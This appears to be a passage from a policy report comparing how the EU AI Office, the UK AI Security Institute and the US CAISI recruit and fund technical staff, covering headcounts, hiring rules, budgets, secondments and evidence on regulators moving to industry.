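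The safety unit had no head in 2025, and it is unclear whether it has one now, since neither Politis nor other coverage of the unit's staffing in the summer of 2026 names anyone. A vacancy would give engineers a reason to hesitate before joining, because they could not tell who would set the unit's research priorities or defend its findings inside the Commission.

The EU AI Office was still building its capacity to recruit when its powers took effect. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) advertised for an administrative assistant in the compliance unit, whose main tasks might include helping to recruit legal, technical and other enforcement staff.

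### How many people supervise AI models in Brussels

Official statements and press reports in 2026 gave very different numbers for the AI Office's staff, partly because they counted different groups. The office also funds research and promotes the use of AI in Europe, so many of its employees do not work on supervising frontier developers. The two units that matter most for supervision are the safety unit, which evaluates the most capable models and their risks, and the regulation and compliance unit, which handles much of the legal enforcement.

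Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave the highest staff count for the EU AI Office before its new powers took effect. She told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

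By the end of July the safety unit had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. A few people may have left since Virkkunen's count, or Virkkunen may have included some whom the later count left out, such as experts on loan from national governments. Politis reported that the safety and compliance units had 71 people between them, which would leave 35 in the compliance unit. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI said that only about 35 people work on enforcement. That figure could refer to either unit, but not to both combined.

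The number of people about to join is less certain. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story carried on 31 July 2026, said the office was expanding by 38 people who would start monitoring AI companies. The European Commission (2026) had invited applications for about 40 contract-agent posts, mainly in the same two units, to be filled during 2027. The numbers are so close that the 38 may well be the same posts, described as though the people were already arriving. If so, the two units would grow from 71 people to about 111 by the end of 2027 if nobody left. If the 38 are a separate group, the total would be nearer 150.

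| Number | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | The whole AI Office, before August 2026 | Virkkunen, via Pisonero Hernández |
| More than 40 | The safety unit, before August 2026 | Virkkunen, via Pisonero Hernández |
| 36 | The safety unit, end of July 2026 | The Next Web |
| 71 | The safety and compliance units together, end of July 2026 | Politis |
| 38 | Additional people to monitor AI companies | ABC News |
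| About 40 | New contract posts during 2027, mainly in the two units | European Commission |
| 160 | The whole office, if it had met its hiring plan for 2025 | Transformer |
| At least 160 | Staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as recommended by the think tank Pour Demain | Christoph |
| At least 200 | The safety and compliance units, as demanded by Axel Voss, a German MEP | Transformer |

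In autumn 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the whole office to about 160. Pour Demain also recommended 160 staff, but all of them would work on supervising general-purpose models. The office's two main supervisory units had 71 people, fewer than half that many. Even 71 is probably too high for this comparison, because the compliance unit also works on parts of the AI Act that have little to do with frontier models.

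Voss's figure is easier to compare because it covers the same two units. They had 71 people, a little over a third of the 200 he asked for. Another 40 would bring them to just over half.

On 18 May 2026, five MEPs from the centre-right and the left wrote to the Commission, warning that the office's "resourcing trajectory" did not appear to match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", according to The Next Web. The signatories were Voss, Brando Benifei, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak and Kristian Vigenin.

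A package of changes to the AI Act adds to those tasks by having the office supervise AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as those built into very large online platforms and search engines. Christoph pointed out that these duties would worsen the office's shortage of resources. So the 40 extra people won't all be available for the work Voss had in mind when he asked for 200.

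The Commission is recruiting legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals as well as technology specialists. If a quarter of the posts went to technology specialists, the AI Office would gain ten. UK AISI already has more than 100 technical staff. It needs fewer lawyers because it has no law to enforce.

The planned schedule for the 2027 recruitment is also slow. Applications closed on 8 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Call CNECT RL AI/2026/FG III-IV* (2026), so the new staff will start about four to sixteen months later. The Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending among other things on talks about the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. An engineer with another offer would therefore have to turn it down without knowing whether the recruitment would go ahead.

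### Whether rules matter more than pay

The two bodies seem to differ more in their rules than in their pay. The AI Office's lead scientific adviser post was well paid by public-sector standards, with an advertised basic salary of about €162,000 to €180,000 a year. UK AISI's top specialist salary of £145,000 is about €165,000 at the exchange rates Transformer used, and EU staff pay much less tax. If low pay were the AI Office's main problem, this should have been one of its easier posts to fill, but it stayed vacant for at least most of a year.

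One post is weak evidence, and a scientist qualified to direct the EU's testing of AI models could earn several times as much at a developer. But UK AISI was competing with the same developers and still recruited Irving from Google DeepMind. So pay may explain why both bodies struggle to hire senior scientists but explain less of why the AI Office struggles more.

#### Founding budgets

Money is a stronger rival explanation. UK AISI began with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, that Transformer cites. UK AISI therefore started with about two and a half times as much money, at the exchange rates of the time, and it had about twice as many staff in the late summer of 2025. Its larger budget could explain the whole difference in headcount, even if hiring rules had no effect. The comparison is crude, since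 a founding budget also pays for computing and research, and the two bodies may not count the same costs.

The AI Office probably has a recruitment problem as well as a budget problem. It had permission to hire 35 people and planned to recruit them in the last months of 2025, but by the time of Virkkunen's reply in 2026 its total had risen only from "more than 125" to "more than 140". Taken at face value, those figures show a net gain of about 15. Departures could account for some of the shortfall, and the Commission may have withdrawn some of the posts.

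#### London

UK AISI has an advantage in being based in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, because engineers can move from a developer to the government without moving house. Google DeepMind had already been in London for more than a decade when the institute was set up. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also describe a cluster of companies and think tanks that has grown up around UK AISI, but much of it arrived after the institute or alongside it, so it cannot explain the first recruits.

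A job in Brussels usually means moving, and Pal's account suggests that European AI experts would rather live elsewhere. Changing the hiring rules would not bring developers such as Google DeepMind to Belgium. Yet the AI Office has managed to recruit from Britain. The first employee of its safety unit, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Grosse-Holz came from UK AISI, and Abate is at Oxford. The office can hire researchers in Britain if they have EU passports, but unlike UK AISI, it normally can't hire the Canadian or Indian engineers who work in London. Some of London's apparent advantage therefore comes from the EU's citizenship rule.

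#### Political backing

UK AISI had the Prime Minister's support from the start. Rishi Sunak's government launched it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the institute still lists backing from No. 10 among its resources. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that its founders set it up to work like a start-up within government. Jade Leung has advised the Prime Minister while helping to lead the institute, and became its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

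The timing suggests that political backing explains the institute's early success better than class approvals do. Irving agreed to join in December 2023, but the institute only approached the Civil Service Commission about its recruitment problem in 2024, so a class approval cannot have persuaded him to leave Google DeepMind. The faster route may have mattered more for the dozens of engineers who followed, most of whom were less likely to wait for a slow employer than someone who had already decided to work in government.

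Political backing also helps to explain why UK AISI got its special route. Section 12 had been law since 2010 and was open to any department with a good enough case. The institute's case rested on urgency and the government's priorities, which would have been much harder to argue without support from the top of government. Irving thinks friction with the rest of government has fallen over time, because a team that uses its freedom to produce results tends to get more freedom. Similarly, the Civil Service Commission says it expanded class approvals as the institute showed that it could keep to the conditions.

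#### Different jobs

Another difference, Uuk suggests, is that many people at UK AISI can concentrate on advanced models without having to regulate anyone. Someone who enjoys research may prefer studying a new model to preparing a legal case about an old one. Irving writes that he expected to set technical research aside when he left Google DeepMind for UK AISI, but found far more scope for it than that. The AI Office can instead offer staff the power to make a company change its model. It acquired that power only in August 2026, so its earlier recruitment is a poor guide to how many people will want to use that power.

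#### How much new rules could change

Hiring rules probably have their own effect, since the AI Office has lost people who wanted to join and normally cannot consider many others. But they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. UK AISI had more money and a better location, and its political backing helped it get better rules as well. With only two bodies to compare, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

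The EU could copy part of the British arrangement without new legislation. Its staff rules already allow the hiring authority to waive the citizenship requirement, much as section 12 allows exceptions to open competition. The Commission could use that power for a small number of technical posts, under published conditions, and replace the general reasoning tests with a coding exercise. It would have to persuade member states that expect their own nationals to hold posts in Brussels, and some would object to an American or British engineer inspecting a European company such as Mistral.

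For now the Commission is adding posts and leaving the rules largely unchanged. If the technology specialists it is seeking for 2027 arrive on time, that would suggest the AI Office's main problem was a lack of funded posts. If many of those posts are still empty at the end of that year, the case for changing the rules will be much stronger.

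## How the US testing centre hires and what its budget buys

CAISI, like UK AISI, can bypass ordinary government hiring in several ways. But it can employ only citizens, like the AI Office, and it has much less money than UK AISI.

### Routes to a permanent post

The default hiring route is the competitive service, in which an agency advertises a post, scores the applicants and chooses from the highest-ranked. The America First Policy Institute calls the ranking and selection rules rigid, and says they began as a safeguard against favouritism. Filling a federal post has taken about 100 days on average in recent years.

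Direct-hire authority removes most of the delay. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can grant it where there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, and has done so for technical AI posts through 2028. The hiring agency still has to advertise, but it can appoint any qualified applicant without scoring and ranking them all. The authority covers both senior and junior posts, provided the salary stays within the normal limits. The institute points out that direct hire makes candidates easier to select, but that attracting them is the harder part.

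Excepted appointments give the agency more freedom, because it can approach a particular person. Two categories, Schedules A and B, cover posts that OPM agrees are impractical to fill through the usual competition. The institute wants OPM to use these schedules to exempt AI posts in general, or whole agencies, which suggests that CAISI cannot yet rely on them for every engineer it wants.

NIST's own pay bands help mainly by letting new hires skip the wait for seniority raises. A new employee on the General Schedule normally starts at the lowest step of a grade and needs 18 years to reach the top one, whereas NIST can start a strong candidate near the top of a band, which suits mid-career engineers. The special senior scientific posts that pay above the cap are scarcer, because OPM controls how many each agency gets.

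A bill before the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would add a stronger hiring power. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary appoint up to 15 "critical technical experts" without regard to the usual laws on appointments and pay. Their salaries could reach the Vice President's official rate, about $290,000 in 2026. Raising 15 salaries from the existing pay cap to that rate would cost only about $1.4 million a year before benefits, so cost seems unlikely to explain the low limit on appointments. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the bill, proposed removing the limit but withdrew his amendment, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear, Roll Call reported.

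None of these routes exempts employees from the citizenship rule. An Indian researcher with a green card and ten years at a developer in San Francisco cannot take a job at CAISI, whereas UK AISI could probably hire the same person. Since a large share of AI researchers in America come from abroad, the centre may well lose more good candidates to this rule than to slow procedures.

The centre's San Francisco office is near OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives it the same advantage that UK AISI has in London. But staff normally have to work in person in San Francisco or Washington, so citizens who live near neither city would usually have to move.

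### Six teams, none of them hiring

CAISI reports directly to the director of NIST and has six teams. Agent Security attacks AI agents, for instance by trying to hijack them, and helps write guidance on making them safer. Chem/Bio and Cyber measure dangerous capabilities. Frontier Assessment compares American and foreign models and works with developers on pre-release tests. Applied Systems studies how AI performs in real work and checks whether the tests measure what they are meant to. Partnerships manages the agreements with developers and does much of the work on voluntary guidelines. Together, the teams have seventeen tasks from the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025.

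In December 2025 the centre was looking for people in most of these fields. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited software engineers, AI researchers, biologists, hacking experts and anyone else who thought they might fit to get in touch. It mentioned federal jobs, guest research and collaborations with non-profits. By 30 September 2026 CAISI listed every team as not hiring. Only Applied Systems still offered a way to join, through a research associateship run by the National Academies.

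The government's financial year also ended on 30 September. The centre has not explained why it stopped hiring, but its finances would be a good reason.

### What Congress has provided

The centre had about $15 million for fiscal 2026. Congress appropriated up to $10 million, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. The loan ended with the fiscal year on 30 September 2026, the day the careers page last changed. Unless the centre has savings or a new source of money, its budget has fallen by a third, and it would have to stop hiring even if good candidates applied.

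The centre's appropriation is also a maximum. The statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, of which "up to" $10 million is for the centre.

The White House requested much more for fiscal 2027, $27 million according to IFP. This included an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. Officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models whose hacking abilities caught much of the government unprepared in spring 2026.

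Congress has not yet decided on the request. The House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would give the Commerce Department, NIST and several other agencies $670 million less overall than in 2026. The committee's Democrats say it would take $981 million from Commerce and make cuts at NIST.

Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that neither chamber of Congress had finished the annual spending bills by the end of November. A temporary law keeps the government open until 11 December. Another will most likely follow, and Senator Mike Rounds expects it to last until February or March. Such laws generally hold agencies' funding at existing levels, so the centre could stay at the old $10 million rate for about half of fiscal 2027 unless it gets an exception. If Congress misses the deadline, agencies will face their third funding lapse of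 the year, which could make it harder for the centre to recruit people who have secure jobs elsewhere.

H.R. 9363 would not solve this problem, because it authorises money without providing it. Appropriators can give an agency less than the authorised amount, and often do. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but the section establishing the centre would expire five years after becoming law. The Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June, a week after its introduction, which is the latest step listed in the American Institute of Physics' *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

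The bill passed its committee unanimously, yet its $20 million is $7 million less than the White House requested, and Obernolte himself called it insufficient. He proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, then withdrew that one too. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said he favoured more money, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the figure to a House rule that stops new bills from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which is $20 million for the centre.

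Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had included $300 million over three years in the draft of a much larger bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and opposition to that provision has left the bill almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

### What each employee costs

IFP estimated what the centre needs by working out how many people each task in the AI Action Plan would take. A "limited" centre, which would run basic tests, write baseline standards and leave many secondary tasks undone, would cost $26 million a year. An "equipped" centre able to do everything in the plan would cost up to $84 million. The largest item in the equipped centre's budget is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. Running the tests and monitoring the field would cost another $13.7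 million.

The model charges the same amount for every employee. It starts from $195,200, the federal pay cap in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, which gives about $350,000. The multiplier comes from NIST's own budget, where internal operations cost 1.78 times as much as salaries. IFP then adds 10 per cent for other overhead, and on top of that subtotal another 10 per cent for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. The full cost per employee is therefore

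$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000.

At $350,000 each, $15 million pays for about 43 people if none of it goes to computing or contracts. The table repeats this calculation for other budgets, first without IFP's allowances and then with them. All the headcounts are estimates, and those in the last column include managers and support staff.

| Yearly budget | What it represents | Staff if nothing else is bought | Staff with overhead, contracts and computing |
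|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation without the loan | 29 | 22 |
| $15 million | Fiscal 2026 with the loan | 43 | 33 |
| $20 million | Authorised by H.R. 9363 | 57 | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre | 74 | 57 |
| $27 million | White House request for 2027 | 77 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped centre | 240 | 185 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 286 | 220 |

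IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical ones. At that ratio, a staff of 33 would include about 28 to 30 people who can test models or analyse the results.

IFP admits that the flat rate in its model overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. It also describes $195,200 as a midpoint for technical staff, although that was the most an ordinary specialist could earn. For it to be the midpoint, many staff would have to earn more than the cap, far more than the 15 in H.R. 9363. IFP may also have counted some overhead twice, since the 1.8 multiplier already includes NIST's running costs. Without the extra 10 per cent, $15 million would pay for 36 people instead of 33.

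The allowance for computing looks too small. At 8 per cent, a limited centre would have about $1.8 million a year for it and an equipped one about $5.7 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with 80 to 150 technical staff, which would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run and another $155 million to $275 million to set up. The running costs come to roughly $840,000 to $1 million a year per technical employee. The proposal includes a computing facility secure enough to protect a developer's model weights from foreign intelligence services. The deepest tests would require the weights to be held there, and the facility would take years to build.

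IFP also expects most tests to run for many years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work. But many recent tests have become too easy for new models within a year or two, so the engineers would probably have to keep writing new ones. Because the omissions seem larger than the double-counting, $84 million is more likely to be too low than too high for a centre that does everything in the plan, though a government could reasonably decide that it needs only part of the plan.

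### How far behind Britain

Transformer reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News put the centre's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, and the Federation of American Scientists' proposal put it at roughly one-tenth. The estimates differ mostly in whether they count the loan. UK AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, which is 5.9 times the centre's $15 million with the loan and 8.9 times its $10 million appropriation alone.

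The staff ratio is harder to interpret. If it refers to everyone at UK AISI, about 250 people in August 2025, the American centre could have had up to about 80 people. But $15 million for 80 people is less than $190,000 each to cover salaries, benefits, computing and everything else. If the ratio refers to technical staff, of whom UK AISI has just over 100, the centre would have had around 30, close to what IFP's cost model predicts. The number could still be larger, because guest researchers and people on other organisations' payrolls may count as staff without costing the centre a full salary. A fair estimate for mid-2026 is between 30 and 80 people, with the permanent technical staff nearer the bottom of that range.

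Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and that its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models. The praise is hearsay, and it is a little less impressive than it sounds because few other offices in Washington test frontier models. But it is plausible, since a centre that can afford only 30 specialists can be selective, and someone like Christiano makes it easier to recruit others.

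Skilled staff don't fully make up for a small headcount. Thirty people in six teams average five per team, so two resignations could remove the only person who understands a particular test. Officials also cannot examine several new models at once without postponing other work. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the centre. UK AISI could absorb such a loss much more easily.

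### The tightest limit

Hiring law probably limits the centre less than its other constraints do. Direct-hire authority already covers the engineers it needs, and it can hire some of its other staff through excepted appointments. The citizenship rule is a bigger obstacle, but the United States has far more citizens with experience in frontier AI than Britain does, and UK AISI has filled 100 technical posts, partly by recruiting in London.

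Pay matters more, particularly for senior staff. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector. Even so, the centre attracted Christiano, and in April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director on a government salary. The White House ended his appointment after four days.

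The budget limits hiring more directly, because at $10 million the centre cannot afford many more people even if they accept its salaries. Kratsios agreed at the same hearing that the centre could use more resources.

Yet these sums are small by federal standards, so the centre's budget is largely a political choice. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70 per cent of its $1.1 billion core research account, or some $770 million. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take 9 per cent of that. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could pay the centre to run tests for them. NIST's other laboratories would resist losing the money, and appropriators might object to a transfer so far above their "up to $10 million". But an administration that considered the centre's work urgent could at least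 have let it keep hiring.

So political will looks like the tightest limit, although the evidence is mixed. The White House asked Congress to nearly double the centre's money, which suggests it is not simply hostile. But it also stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June and, according to Transformer, consulted it only marginally over export controls on Anthropic's models. A White House official told The Information that the three officials would move because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. This explanation suggests that the administration wants the expertise closer to the President. Some people told the Associated Press that this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Others feared that officials would soften its findings to suit the industry. If they do, the experts who care most about independence are the most likely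 to leave.

H.R. 9363 would protect the centre from some of this by giving it a basis in law and a place in any White House process on AI policy, and by allowing its director to publish evaluations. But the bill would also deny the centre any regulatory power and forbid governments to use information from a developer to regulate the activities that information concerns. An engineer who joined to change what developers do would still have to rely on persuasion.

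### A different home for the centre

Several proposals would get round the budget or the hiring rules by placing some of the work outside NIST.

The least disruptive option is a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could take money from philanthropists and companies to support the agency's work. The EPIC Act, which Congress has considered twice without passing, would create one. IFP likes the idea because a foundation could pay for large fellowship programmes and partnerships without waiting for appropriations. The foundation could not simply top up CAISI staff's pay, because a federal criminal law generally bars outsiders from supplementing an official's salary. If frontier developers donated, they would be helping to fund the centre that tests their own models.

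A national laboratory would do more to raise pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department set up an AI research centre like those that MITRE runs for the government. Its staff would not be civil servants, so the federal pay scale and hiring rules would not apply. According to the proposal, new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers five times or more, but some would accept less in return for the freedom to choose their own problems and publish, as researchers do when they leave companies for universities.

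The laboratory could start with a few dozen researchers for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares the full version to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. That is only $186,000 per employee for all expenses, barely half of IFP's figure, so a laboratory that used its freedom to pay near-market salaries would have to be much smaller or cost much more.

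The laboratory would also take time to set up. Recent centres of this kind have taken about 18 months from announcement to launch, and frontier developers release several generations of models in that time. The laboratory could not replace CAISI either, because federal rules require the sponsoring agency to have enough expertise to judge the centre's work. Commerce would still need good engineers on government salaries. The proposal allows for this by having CAISI oversee the laboratory.

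Congress could instead make the centre a separate agency or move it to another department. The draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would take it out of NIST, keep it within Commerce and have it license the private auditors that large developers would have to hire. H.R. 9363 only permits the Commerce Secretary to study a move within the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Departments of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce exists to promote business and may not welcome findings that delay a profitable model. Energy seems the most natural choice because it has national security expertise and supercomputers.

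Moving the centre would do little for recruitment by itself. In another department, its engineers could lose NIST's flexible pay bands and move to the General Schedule, and the reorganisation would take up much of their managers' time. A separate agency could compete for staff only if Congress also gave it the freedom to set pay that it gave the banking regulators in 1989, and enough money to use that freedom.

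## Secondments, fixed-term posts and moves back to industry

Governments can also borrow experts or employ them for a fixed period, which avoids some of the obstacles to permanent hiring. But most of them will return to the field they came from, and some will want a job at a company whose models they have tested.

### Who pays borrowed experts and who directs them

| Route | Who pays | Usual length | Whose instructions the person follows | Main conflict rules |
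|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK secondment | The home employer, which the department usually reimburses | Up to two years | The department's | Civil service rules and the secondment agreement |
| UK AISI post with a minimum stay | The institute | At least 24 months | The institute's | Civil service rules, including those on later jobs |
| US assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency and the home institution, as they agree | Up to two years, extendable to four | The agency's | Federal conflict-of-interest law |
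| Guest research at NIST | Usually the home institution or a fellowship | As agreed | Shared between NIST and the home institution | The research agreement |
| US Tech Force | The agency | One or two years | The agency's | Federal conflict-of-interest law |
| EU scientific panel | The member's own employer; the Commission may pay for particular tasks | Two years | Nobody's, since members must act independently | Independence from developers and public declarations of interest |

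A British secondee works for a department but still depends on her home employer for her next promotion. That matters little if she comes from a university. If she comes from OpenAI, she could learn about rivals' unreleased models before going back, and keeping her away from OpenAI's own models would not prevent this.

The jobs that the UK's AI Security Institute advertises avoid the problem of a second employer, and some come with a minimum stay. Its *Cyber Security researcher* advert required applicants to be able to join for at least 24 months and work at least four days a week. The 24 months can only be an expectation, because a British employee can resign by giving notice. The four-day minimum, however, lets someone keep a part-time post elsewhere, which helps attract academics but divides their loyalty.

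The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets American agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profits. Companies are not eligible, so CAISI could borrow a professor from Berkeley, and possibly an engineer from METR, but nobody from Anthropic. The big attraction is that the borrowed person keeps her home salary, which the agency can reimburse even if it is above the federal cap. The National Science Foundation, which uses many borrowed academics to run its grant programmes, has reimbursed some salaries above the cap. During the assignment, conflict-of-interest law treats the borrowed person much like a federal employee, so an engineer from METR could not help CAISI decide whether to give METR a contract.

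CAISI would still need money to reimburse a secondee's home institution, though other agencies could lend it staff without charge. IFP suggests both methods, but only as stopgaps that would not be enough even for its "limited" version of the centre.

Guest researchers cost the centre less, and they can be foreigners, which makes hosting them one of the few ways round the citizenship rule. But they are not government employees, so NIST has to rely mainly on the terms of their agreement to control conflicts of interest. This is good enough for someone working on a statistical method, but probably not for someone handling an unreleased model.

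The US Tech Force mostly recruits engineers early in their careers, at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Partner companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, can also lend it managers, who take leave from their jobs. The companies have also promised to consider former members for jobs. This promise is a sensible way to attract people to a scheme that mostly builds software for federal agencies. But if CAISI took on some Tech Force members, it would employ testers whose most likely next employers are the companies they test.

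The European Commission appointed the 60 members of its scientific panel in June 2026. They advise part-time and can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that seems dangerous. They also help to design tests, and the office can appoint them to carry out an evaluation. If each member gave two days a month, the panel would do the work of about six full-time staff (60 × 2 / 20), compared with the 36 people in the office's safety unit. The AI Act requires members to be independent of developers, which makes their advice more credible but excludes the people who know the newest models best.

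### Why a short stay can be attractive

Knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly, and companies keep much of it secret. Someone who worked at a developer last year knows how its teams train models and which tests they take seriously, even if a confidentiality agreement stops her from passing on details. After five years in government, she may know much less about current practice than a new recruit from industry. Regular turnover keeps some recent experience on the supervisor's staff.

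A short stay also costs the recruit less. At UK AISI's top level, the pay cut of about $250,000 a year before equity comes to $500,000 over two years and $2.5 million over ten. Many engineers who would not choose a government career might accept the smaller loss, especially between jobs, when they have no unvested shares to give up. The large response to the Tech Force is consistent with this.

### What turnover costs

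New staff have to learn the testing software, the developers' procedures and how their own government works. Suppose a recruit's output rises steadily from zero to its full level over r months. Someone who stays T months then does T − r/2 months' worth of work. If r is six, a person who leaves after one year has done nine months' work, 75 per cent of the time paid for. The figure rises to 87.5 per cent after two years and 96 per cent after six years. These losses are bearable, though the formula omits the time colleagues spend on training and the wait for vetting.

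Recruitment is a bigger burden. A technical team of 100 has to replace 50 people a year if its members stay two years on average, but only about 17 if they stay six. With two-year stays, UK AISI would have to keep recruiting at about the pace of its first two years just to stay the same size.

Some work also outlasts a short appointment. The AI Office may have to request documents, evaluate a model and then argue with the developer about what to change, while the developer keeps the same engineers and lawyers. The scientific panel's term ends in June 2028, only ten months after the deadline for most older models to comply with the Act.

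Banking regulators have struggled for decades with staff leaving for industry. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses 34,064 career histories, taken from a professional networking site, of people who had worked for an American banking regulator. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for three years or more, but only 64 per cent of those who started two decades later did. People with more education left sooner. People who post their careers online may change jobs more often than others, so the data could overstate turnover, particularly among younger staff.

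The study also found that regulators lose more people to the private sector when the economy is doing well. AI companies have been growing very fast, so government teams are recruiting at an especially hard time. A slump in the industry would make it easier to hire and keep staff, as a downturn did for the SEC after 2000.

### Do future employers reward toughness or leniency?

An official who hopes to join a regulated company could try to impress it by being tough or by being lenient. Toughness could help because a company that wants expertise will look for someone who has shown that she can find problems and understands the rules. Economists call this the human capital hypothesis. Leniency, which they call rent-seeking, could help because the company may prefer someone who has been helpful and still has friends at the agency. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory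 Capture*, point out that officials can learn what companies reward by watching whom they hire, so rent-seeking doesn't require a corrupt deal and there may be no agreement for an investigator to find.

The best-known evidence for toughness comes from the SEC. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent later joined private law firms. They compared the lawyers who joined these firms with the rest on the damages the SEC won, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

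Lawyers who left for private firms won higher damages where there were any, but their cases were otherwise much like other lawyers' cases. The difference was clearer for those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of this specialisation, rather than a typical firm, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages and about a 7 per cent higher chance of both criminal proceedings and a charge against the chief executive. Lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff showed some signs of leniency.

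The study covers only cases that the SEC had already decided to bring, so its data would not show whether a lawyer had dropped an investigation to please a future employer. *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”* (Hayes, 2015) called the work interesting and creative but considered its limitations too great for meaningful conclusions. That seems a little harsh, because the results are decent evidence against the idea that everyone who leaves for industry goes easy on it while at the SEC.

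Evidence from banking partly supports the SEC findings. If banks rewarded lenient officials with jobs, fewer officials should leave for banks when regulators are strict. Lucca and colleagues found that more left around periods of intense enforcement. The researchers describe this test as somewhat naive, since it covers whole agencies and would miss an individual examiner who did a favour for one bank.

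American patent examiners, who decide whether to accept inventors' applications, provide a much sharper test. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, analysed about a million decisions and linked each to the examiner and the law firm that filed the application. The office assigns applications more or less at random within specialist groups, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked. The researchers could also compare the same examiner's decisions about different firms. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points.

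Patent examiners' leniency towards future employers is unlikely to come only from respect for those firms, which could lead examiners both to approve their work more readily and to want to join them later. This leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near the one that hired them, and to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work. The extra patents seem to have been weaker, since patents granted to a future employer received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations.

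Federal prosecutors show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. *From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026) examines 1,053 prosecutors in 1,588 corporate cases. Companies got a lenient outcome, such as an agreement not to prosecute, in about 37 per cent of cases handled by prosecutors who later joined private practice, against 30 per cent for other prosecutors. Offices do not assign cases at random, and the paper makes no causal claim. An experienced prosecutor earned about $190,000, against $550,000 for a law firm partner without an ownership stake, a gap much like the one in AI.

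These results can all be true. The SEC study compares different lawyers, so talented people who are tough in general and attract good offers would look tough even if each went slightly easier on a future employer. The patent study compares how the same person treats different firms, so it would detect that favouritism. A government could therefore gain from hiring ambitious people who plan to leave, but still need to keep them away from the company they want to join. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), a review on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also concludes that the effects differ between agencies.

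### A field with a handful of employers

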